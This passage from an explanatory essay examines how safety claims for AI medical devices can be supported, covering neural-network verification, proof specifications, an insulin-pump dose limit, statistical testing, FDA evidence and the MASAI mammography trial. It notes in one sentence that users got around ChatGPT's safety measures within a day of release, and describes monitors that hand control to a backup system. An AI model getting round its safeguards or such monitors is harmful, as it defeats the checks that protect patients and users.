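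The best tools repeat this on a large scale, starting with bounds that are quick to compute and splitting wherever those bounds are too loose. In the worst case, each split doubles the work. Guy Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, as Levy and Perl (2026) recount in *Bounding the Black Box*, so no known method is fast in every case. A network can encode a logic puzzle, which helps explain why. For an annual competition between verifiers, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built small networks from puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, so that a verifier finds a violation exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

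Katz and colleagues had their early success with ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that give aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each attempt.

### What current tools can handle

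Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools and on networks with up to 138 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The entry of a network that large doesn't mean the tools could prove much about it. A better guide to what they can prove is a set of six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to verify. He ran the winning tool on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows three of the six networks. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 × 32 pixels and TinyImageNet pictures are 64 × 64. An ε of 2/255 means two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

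| Images and ε | Correct label | Correct label, and proved stable | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Levy and Perl write that exact methods are intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. These results show that the limit is out of date, at least for networks trained with verification in mind, since NP-completeness concerns the worst case and many actual cases are easier. (Levy and Perl prefer statistical certificates, which estimate how often random changes fool a network.)

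But training a network this way makes it much less accurate. Ordinary networks passed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 years ago, whereas the network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 gets 57%. If the maker of the bleed-flagging software retrained it in the same way, its sensitivity might fall well below 95%. The software would then miss more bleeds, and the guarantee would cover only changes in brightness that a radiologist could barely see.

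Proof methods are even less advanced for newer kinds of network. The competition's two vision transformers, which use a design related to the one behind today's chatbots, each have fewer than 80,000 parameters and label only about 60% of images correctly. The large language models in generative devices have billions of parameters.

### From the proof to the patient

Suppose that the tools improve until size no longer matters. To get from a proof to the conclusion that a device will not harm anyone, a maker would need all of these premises:

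- The specification captures every harm.
- The mathematical model of the patient and the hospital is right.
- The network satisfies the specification.
- The system running in the hospital matches the one in the proof.

If a proof's assumptions are all true, its conclusion is true. For the example software, the natural specification to try is that it detects every bleed. Formally, for every scan x, if x shows a bleed, the software flags x.

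Software that flags every scan would satisfy a requirement to flag every scan that shows a bleed, so the maker must also require it to leave all other scans unflagged. A more serious problem is that a verifier works with pixel values, so someone has to define, in terms of pixels, exactly which scans show a bleed. Anyone who could write that definition would already have a perfect detector and would not need the network.

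Local robustness avoids the problem by taking its labels from scans that radiologists have already read, but it is a poor substitute. A network can be robust around one of the ten missed bleeds and so miss it in every slightly altered copy of the scan. If ε is large enough to erase a faint bleed, a good detector should change its answer, which violates the property. Even a proof that the device detects every bleed would not cover harm to a patient with a different emergency whose scan waits behind the flagged ones.

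One way to state the specification without a detector is to start with a mathematical model of heads, bleeds and scanners that generates images. The specification then requires the software to flag every image that the model generates from a head with a bleed. Some of the competition entries work like this. In one, the network under test steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates those images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then cover every combination of these four numbers, which is far easier than covering every possible image.

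The guarantee then depends entirely on the premise about the model. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a generator trained on past scans may never produce a bleed beside a metal clip, or one in a patient who moved during the scan. In another of the competition's benchmarks, the property covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof that no unflagged scan waits more than an hour would also need a model of the hospital, with assumptions that a radiologist is on duty and reads at a certain speed.

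A verifier can settle only the premise about the network, that it "detects every bleed." That premise is false for this software because it missed ten bleeds, so no advance in proof methods could prove it.

When a property might be true, the maker also has to trust the verifier, a program that may itself have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool in a competition that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, compared with one from the winner. They hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

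The running system can also differ from the one in the proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the software version and the chip. A scan whose score is almost exactly at the threshold might be flagged on one hospital's server and not on another's. Sometimes the proof covers only a small part of the product. In a benchmark on harmful answers from medical chatbots, described by Ladner and colleagues, the tools verify a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. This network sorts sentences that a language model has already turned into lists of numbers, and the proof does not cover the language model.

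*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI agents, lists much the same dependencies and treats them as the conditions that give a proof its meaning. This is reasonable, because a statement such as "Proved, assuming exact arithmetic and scans from this generator" is specific enough to check and can serve as one piece of evidence in a wider safety argument.

### An insulin pump with a proved limit

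Proof is much more useful when engineers can express a harm in quantities that the program controls. In a fictional insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, a learned predictor takes the patient's recent glucose readings every five minutes and proposes a dose. The predictor is sometimes wrong, and no proof can rule that out. The maker has put a few lines of ordinary code between the predictor and the motor.

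The code enforces a limit L on the insulin delivered in any three hours. The patient's doctor sets L, say at 6 units. Before each dose, the code calculates S, the total insulin delivered in the past three hours. The pump then delivers the smaller of the proposed dose and L − S. If the proposed dose is negative or isn't a number, the pump delivers nothing.

A short proof shows that the three-hour total never exceeds L. A new pump has delivered nothing, so the total starts below L. If the total S just before a dose is at most L, the code adds at most L − S, so the new total is at most S + (L − S) = L. Between doses the total can only fall, as old doses drop out of the three-hour window. So the limit holds after every dose, however long the pump runs.

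This argument does not rely on the predictor, so the limit holds even when the predictor is wrong. Suppose the pump has delivered 4.5 units and a faulty reading leads the predictor to propose 40 more, a dose that could kill. The pump delivers only the 1.5 units left under the limit.

The patient can still be harmed in several ways. Those 1.5 units may be too much for a patient who has just been running or has skipped lunch, even though the dose is within the limit. The limit also doesn't prevent the pump from delivering too little insulin, which can be fatal as well. A pump that never delivered any insulin would satisfy the specification. The doctor might type 60 instead of 6. The patient might inject extra insulin with a pen, which the pump doesn't record, or the tube might block, so that the code counts insulin that never reached the body.

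The maker could try to prove something closer to what patients care about, such as that the pump never pushes glucose below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. That requires a model of the patient. Suppose that in the model one unit of insulin lowers glucose by between 20 and 60 mg/dL. At a reading of 150, with no earlier insulin still acting, the code can allow 1.3 units, because even the largest drop, 78, leaves the patient at 72. If hard exercise raises the effect to 90 per unit, the same dose takes the patient down to 33, low enough to cause a seizure. The proof is still correct, but it covers only patients whose response to insulin stays within the modeled range.

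The maker can prove a modest property that needs almost no assumptions, or a more valuable one that depends on assumptions about physiology. It is probably sensible to prove both and to be clear about which is which.

### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, proofs about real software took experts years, and few device makers could have justified the cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*.

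The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic restated 239 of these tests as properties to prove. For any input under 64 MB, the program should exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

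Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models well because it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense. The checker, a small piece of code, rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. A regulator could rerun the checker on Claude's proofs without having to trust Claude or know how it works.

The guarantee covers only those entry points, in a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, and it doesn't exclude other bugs. An image library that turned every scan into a blank picture and then exited normally could pass. Hospital servers mostly use x86 processors instead, but work on those has begun. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Both projects narrow the gap between the proof and the running system by proving things about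 the compiled program, which is what the processor runs, so nobody has to assume that the compiler translated the source code correctly.

For a device maker, the main effect is on the code around the model. In the bleed-flagging product, that code opens the image files, attaches each flag to a patient and reorders the queue. Mistakes there can hurt people just as a missed bleed can. If a flag is attached to the wrong patient's scan, the patient with the bleed keeps waiting. Without defining a bleed, the maker can specify that "every flag carries the same patient number as the scan it came from" or that "the software either processes each scan it receives or reports an error". Such properties were always provable in principle. If proving them comes to require little enough work, a regulator could reasonably ask why a maker has not done so.

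Making proofs easier to write does not make it easier to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but the insulin example supports them. A language model could write the proof of the three-hour limit in minutes, but choosing 6 units takes a doctor who knows the patient. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the field, but says the label "formally verified" gives him little confidence in a system because people mean very different things by it.

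### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proof, or something close to it, to be the goal for AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The paper's seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The paper mainly concerns AI systems much more powerful than a bleed detector, but it cites medical devices as an example of the strict certification such systems should face.

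They argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade as engineers understood structures better. This comparison supports using theory over trial and error, but it does not quite support proof, since the engineers used their theory to add safety margins and some bridges still fell.

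A guarantee under this programme may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, which is less absolute than the programme's name suggests. The authors want society to decide, ideally by collective deliberation, how much risk the specification allows. The programme is therefore a demanding form of the weak claim.

Critics mainly doubt the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies only to a simplified representation of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had guarantees that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the approach hasn't solved the problem ("you've just moved it around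 a bit"), because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from a supporter of the programme, concedes that every guarantee is about a model but argues that the model can be deliberately cautious and needn't be exact. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true without anyone knowing the temperature. The reply adds that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least lets others inspect them.

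This partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, because moving a problem is useful if it makes the problem easier to examine. A diabetes specialist can look at "20 to 60 mg/dL per unit" and object that it ignores exercise, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers inside a predictor.

However, a more cautious model makes the device less useful. If the maker widens the range to 20 to 90, the code can allow only about 0.8 units at a reading of 150, and a patient who responds weakly to insulin gets a drop of just 16. The bleed-flagging software would lose far more. A model that included every way a bleed might look would also include faint smudges that appear on many healthy scans, so the software could meet the specification only by flagging most of the queue. Dickson's objection is therefore much more serious for a proof about bleeds than for a proof about doses.

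The supporters also propose planning for the model to be wrong. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and if the two diverge, it hands control to a simpler, more conservative system. A related design lets an advanced controller act only while a simple backup could still bring the system back to safety. How well these designs work depends on the backup. If the bleed-flagging software shuts itself off, the radiologist goes back to reading scans in order of arrival, and patients are no worse off than before the hospital bought it. An insulin pump can stop delivering, but it can't remove the insulin already in the patient's body, and the patient can't safely go without insulin for long.

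## How much can testing show about rare failures?

A maker that cannot prove its software detects every bleed can still run it on many scans and count the mistakes. This requires scans that radiologists have already labelled, but not a definition of a bleed in terms of pixels, and it works for a network of any size. But testing can easily miss rare failures. Software that fails once in 10,000 cases will get through a test of 300 cases without a mistake 97% of the time, so a test of that size can rarely distinguish it from software that never fails.

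### The rule of three

A clean result does rule out high failure rates. Suppose the software fails on each case with an unknown probability p. It then handles one case correctly with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, testers stop believing in a value of p when it would give the clean run a chance of less than 5%, so the largest believable p is the solution of:

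(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1% (as a check, 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049). A claim of "below 1 in 10,000" requires about 30,000 cases without a failure, and no number of cases brings 3/n to zero.

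*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was a reminder of this for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 60 such operations without cutting a bile duct may still have a risk of up to 5% of cutting one in each operation.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the rule's "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the software has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a maker tries twenty versions that each fail on 1% of cases, and tests each on a fresh set of 300, it will more likely than not have at least one test with no failures to show a regulator.

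The tester also has to count only the cases where the failure could have occurred. Suppose the maker of the bleed-flagging software checked whether each flag in its study went to the right patient, and found no errors. The study had 10,000 scans, but only 1,170 of them received a flag, so only those 1,170 count. The rule then supports an error rate below about 1 in 390 flags, rather than the 1 in 3,300 that 10,000 cases would give.

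If one of n test cases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the maker needs roughly 475 cases instead of 300 to claim a rate below 1%.

### What the rule assumes

The calculation multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which is correct only if the cases are independent. If the 300 scans come from 100 patients scanned three times each, the software will tend to get all three of a patient's scans right or all three wrong. The test then provides little more information than 100 independent cases would, and the bound is nearer 3% than 1%.

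Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when an assessor suspects that one failure makes the next more likely, a test run with no failures can justify less confidence than a run with a few. Software that fails in long streaks, for instance whenever one badly calibrated scanner is in use, can pass many tests in a row because no streak has started yet. A few isolated failures are evidence that the software does not fail in streaks.

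The cases must also be a random sample from the population in which people will use the device. If the maker left out scans that were blurred because the patient moved, 300 clean results bound the failure rate for patients who lie still. (What follows when a hospital's patients differ from the tested ones is a large subject of its own.)

The third assumption is that the tester knows the right answer for each case. For head scans, the reference is usually a radiologist's reading, and radiologists miss faint bleeds. If the software misses the same bleeds, the test counts its results as correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the tester's answers now matter more. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, a maker needs reference answers that are wrong less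 often than that, and few medical datasets can be labeled that accurately.

### The 200 bleeds, and the 20 on mobile scanners

The bleed-flagging software found 190 of 200 bleeds. Because it missed some, its maker needs both a lower and an upper bound on its sensitivity. A 95% confidence interval, which contains, roughly, the true values that would make the observed result unsurprising, runs from about 91% to 98% here. The measured sensitivity of 95% is therefore compatible with software that misses, in the long run, about 4 to 18 of every 200 bleeds.

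Specificity is known much more precisely. The maker had 9,800 scans without a bleed, so the interval around 90% is only about 0.6 percentage points either way. Of the study's 10,000 scans, only those from the 200 patients with a bleed provide evidence about missed bleeds. To narrow the interval for sensitivity to one percentage point either way, the maker would need about 1,800 bleeds, which would require about 90,000 scans at two bleeds per hundred.

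Estimates for smaller groups are even less certain. Of the 200 bleeds, 20 were imaged on mobile scanners, which staff wheel to patients who are too ill to move. The software missed 3 of these, a rate of 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. The results are therefore consistent both with mobile scanners posing no problem and with the software missing more than a third of bleeds in some of the hospital's sickest patients.

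The software missed 7 of 180 bleeds (about 4%) on the other scanners, compared with 3 of 20 on mobile scanners. This difference may be due to chance. If the type of scanner had no effect, three or more of the ten misses would still fall among the 20 mobile cases about one time in fifteen, so a maker that checks fifteen such groups should expect about one to look this bad by luck. The sensible response is to collect more bleeds from mobile scanners, about 200 of them if the maker wants to know a 15% miss rate to within five percentage points. Until then, there isn't enough evidence to tell an intensive care unit that the software catches 95% of bleeds on its mobile scanner.

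### A million years of testing

Under the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes a manageable number of tests. Other industries have set far stricter targets, and two papers from 1993 showed how much testing those would require.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical requirement for aircraft computers, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of over a million years to see one failure if they tested a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

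Butler and Finelli also looked at a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear because the bugs that remain rarely cause failures.

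They allow one exception: a system that receives inputs slowly in use may be testable if a computer can test it quickly. At one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing would shrink to about 16 months. Medical imaging software is closer to this case than to an aircraft's controls, because a server can process stored scans far faster than patients arrive. The number of patients limits testing instead. Even if a rival product never missed a bleed in testing, its maker would need about 30,000 bleeds to claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. Finding that many would take some 1.5 million emergency head scans, and somebody would have to label them all.

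Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a "prior", a set of beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it as results come in. Suppose the observer begins with no idea at all and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of n clean cases is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of 2n clean cases is 1/(2n + 1). So once the observer has seen n clean cases, the chance that the next n will also be clean is:

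(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

This is just over one half for any n. (Littlewood and Strigini measured operation in hours and got exactly one half.) If the bleed-flagging software had caught all 200 bleeds, an observer with this prior should be 99.5% sure that it will catch the next one, but only about 50% sure that it will catch all of the next 200. A hospital that scans 10,000 heads a year would see 200 bleeds within a year.

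In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini write that the failure rate someone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect, so it would be absurd to apply one limit to all systems. They deny having set such a limit, although people often cite these papers as proof that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000.

### What earlier evidence can add

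A uniform prior is unrealistic, as Littlewood and Strigini admit, because it gives a failure rate of 99% as much weight as one of 1%. Makers know something about their product before the final test. They may have sold similar products for years or proved that part of the code is correct.

Such knowledge helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an engineer would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. The engineer would already have to believe that the chance was close to even, so the test would add almost nothing.

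They are also sceptical about track records. If a company's development method has succeeded on all n products so far, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that chance is 6/7, or about 86%, even assuming the sixth product is like the others.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers use partial knowledge without inventing a complete prior. As Salako and Zhao describe it, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method then finds the most pessimistic prior that fits the statement.

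In the earlier example of wrong-patient flags, the maker wants to show that fewer than 1 flag in 10,000 goes to the wrong patient. Its proofs about the code that attaches flags make it 90% confident that the rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic assumption consistent with this is that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 if the maker is right and just over 1 in 10,000 if it is wrong. The odds that the maker is right start at 9 to 1, and each flag that goes to the right patient multiplies them by 0.99999/0.9999, or about 1.00009. Reaching 95% confidence, which means odds of 19 to 1, takes about 8,300 flags without an error.

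| Confidence before testing | Clean flags needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior evidence can therefore cut the testing to about a quarter of the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. Weak prior evidence, handled this cautiously, does not reduce it at all. The danger is in the bottom row, where a maker that is confident enough at the start can skip the test altogether. A regulator who accepts the 8,300 flags is relying mostly on the 90%, and ought to examine the proof behind it at least as closely as the test results. Salako and Zhao also warn assessors who doubt that the cases are independent. If their initial confidence is too low, good test results will eventually reduce it, so they should not test until they have better grounds for confidence.

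*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic estimate can lead to bad decisions later. This is a fair point in medicine, where keeping a useful device out of hospitals also harms patients. But this approach depends on the honesty of whoever supplies the prior, usually the company selling the device.

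### A certificate with a number in it

These calculations don't determine how low the failure rate has to be. In a scheme published in April 2026, Levy and Perl propose that a public authority decide this before anyone tests. The authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ (delta), and an input domain, ε, the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate within that domain, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

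RoMA examines one input at a time. For the bleed-flagging software it would go like this:

1. Take a scan that the software classifies correctly and make many copies, each with random changes no larger than ε.
2. Run the software on every copy and record the highest confidence it gives to a wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
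4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a random change would push the wrong answer over the threshold.

gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of scans in one category, such as those showing a bleed, and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the averaged values.

The scheme is attractive because it separates the value judgement from the measurement, needs no access to the inside of the model, and lets anybody repeat the test against the same δ and ε. Levy and Perl report that on small aircraft networks, where exact counting is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true figures.

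The weakness that the RoMA paper discusses most is its reliance on the normal distribution. RoMA estimates the probability of failures that never occurred in the sample by extending a normal curve into its tail. When random characters were changed in text given to language models, the scores often failed the normality check even after being transformed, and no formal guarantee was possible. Even when the scores pass, a few thousand samples can show that the middle of a distribution looks normal, but not what happens one time in a billion.

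Hoeffding's inequality is the more serious obstacle. Levy and Perl call it conservative. For a δ of 1% at 95% confidence, the sampling margin alone requires about 15,000 scans, compared with 300 under the rule of three. Their demonstration uses a δ of one in a billion, which would require more than two billion billion images at the 99% confidence they mention. It is a worked illustration about automatic emergency braking in cars rather than medical devices, and it includes no measured failure rate for any real braking system.

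For the bleed-flagging software, the scheme would also leave out the most important failures, the bleeds that the software misses even without any disturbance. gRoMA samples only inputs that the software already classifies correctly, so it would start from the 190 bleeds that the software found and ignore the 10 that it missed. With 190 scans, it could certify at best that small disturbances make the software lose fewer than about 9% of the bleeds it would otherwise catch. That would be useful to a hospital, but the hospital would want the plain miss rate first. An authority could still publish a limit in advance, as the scheme proposes, and use an ordinary test on labelled scans to check whether the software meets it. This would not settle whether a numerical limit is the right goal.

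### What makers have tested

The public evidence for most devices is much weaker than this. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the FDA's published summaries for 691 devices that reached the market by July 2023. More than half of the summaries gave no sample size, and the median among the rest was 300. By the rule of three, a flawless result on 300 cases supports a failure rate below 1%. If only some of the 300 patients had the disease, the result supports a weaker claim about missed disease.

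*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that the makers of 22.8% of the devices in that field reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to a predicate device.

Accuracy on stored cases also does not show whether patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for trials of every AI-enabled device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from a plan filed in advance, though their own table classes four of the 34 as retrospective. Only 3 devices had a trial whose main outcome was something patients experience or die of, such as a stroke or a readmission to hospital. Radiology had 1,059 devices and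 3 trials. A quarter of all the trials enrolled fewer than 100 people.

These figures probably understate the evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through identifiers in the FDA's summary pages, so they could easily miss a study that a university began after clearance, and they could not see makers' unpublished work. They also had no comparison group without AI, so the audit doesn't show that AI-enabled devices are worse tested than others. But even if there were really ten times as many outcome trials, they would cover only about 2% of devices.

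Part of the reason is the number of patients a trial would need. Suppose that 40% of patients with a brain bleed die within a month, and that faster reading would reduce this to 38%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 9,300 patients with bleeds in each group. If two in every hundred scans show a bleed, the trial would need over 900,000 scans in total. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers run outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance. For this software, 2,000 emergency scans would include about 40 bleeds, far too few to detect such a difference in deaths. A trial could more realistically measure the time from scan to treatment, but researchers would have to argue separately that the minutes saved help patients.

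### The Swedish breast screening trial

The MASAI trial shows what a large randomised trial can establish. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram, then one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

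The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. They include cancers that the radiologists missed, and they are often aggressive. The AI group had 82 among 53,043 women (1.55 per 1,000), and the control group had 93 among 52,872 (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

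The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if the top of the confidence interval stayed below 1.20, meaning that AI was unlikely to raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The top was 1.18, so the result narrowly met that standard. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. A gap of 11 cancers in 106,000 women could easily be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries *The Lancet*'s press release, nevertheless presents the 12% reduction as a finding.

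Sensitivity was higher in the AI group, where readers found 338 of 420 cancers at screening (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the control group. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. Two years of follow-up can't show how many there were of each.

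MASAI therefore supports the claim that, in a Swedish screening programme with moderately to highly experienced radiologists and one type of mammography machine, this software can replace the second reader for most women without raising the interval cancer rate by more than about 18%. At worst, that means roughly one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women screened. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do, which is a large benefit to set against that risk. The trial was not designed to show whether fewer women die, and it does not support removing the last human reader.

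By the rule of three, a harm from the software that happened to none of the 53,043 women in the AI group could still happen to about 1 woman in 17,700. At that rate, a national programme that screens a million women a year would see more than 50 cases annually.

The evidence also comes from one version of the product, since MASAI used version 1.7 of a system called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. A clinic that installs version 2.1 has good reason to expect results at least as good as MASAI's, but no randomised trial of that version has confirmed this.

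## How far does a safety claim depend on where and how the device is used?

The MASAI result comes from one country's screening programme and one type of mammography machine. A clinic elsewhere can buy the same version of the software, but its patients, machines and staff are different, so the software's error rate may be different there too.

### What the maker states and what the hospital does

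The intended use of a device is its general purpose. The bleed-flagging software, for example, is intended to move head CT scans with a suspected bleed to the front of the queue. The indications for use are more specific. DiMe's *Quick Guide on Intended Use and Indication for Use* explains that they name the disease or condition and the patients, for example adults in an emergency department with a suspected brain bleed. The FDA counts the indications as part of the intended use. A new indication can change the intended use so much that the maker needs premarket approval, and FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* gives the criteria for deciding when it does.

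Off-label use is when a clinician uses the device outside these limits, for instance on a child. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the intended use depends on the company's "objective intent". Evidence of that intent can come from its advertising, the product's design or the circumstances of sale. But the intended use does not change merely because the company knows that doctors use its device in a new way. If the company knows that a children's hospital runs its software on every patient, that knowledge alone does not change its safety claim.

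Off-label use is often a deliberate and sensible medical decision. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is different, though the two can overlap. For example, a tired doctor might take the absence of a flag as an all-clear. The British guidance *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* tells makers to document such misuse scenarios and to include only indications for which they can show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

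A device can be used in conditions that differ from those its manufacturer specified. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) divide responsibility for the safety of industrial machines between the manufacturer and the operating company. The manufacturer claims that the machine is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the operating company claims that it is acceptably safe as actually used. In medicine, the hospital would be responsible for the second claim, which a certificate does not cover.

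### Why a hospital is harder to fence off than a road

Makers of self-driving vehicles state the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as motorways in daylight without snow, and call these the operational design domain. According to Hawkins in *Defining the operating environment*, a maker must then show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain, detects when it has left, and then reaches a safe state by stopping or handing control to a driver. A maker that can't show this has to narrow the domain.

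Some of this carries over to hospitals. The bleed-flagging software could read the scanner model and the patient's age from the image file and refuse scans outside its limits, but it can't tell from the file whether a radiologist is on duty. The University of York's healthcare guidance, *Defining the operating environment*, notes that even autonomous clinical systems are likely to interact a great deal with people. It recommends that designers describe "work-as-done" rather than "work-as-imagined". For example, the maker may imagine that a radiologist reads every unflagged scan within an hour, when at three in the morning one radiologist may be covering three hospitals.

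Hospital software also lacks an obvious safe state, whereas a car can stop at the roadside. If the bleed-flagging software rejects a scan, the scan stays in the queue without a flag and looks exactly like one the software classified as normal, unless the screen marks it "not assessed". A doctor who knows the software's limits may also lawfully use it beyond them.

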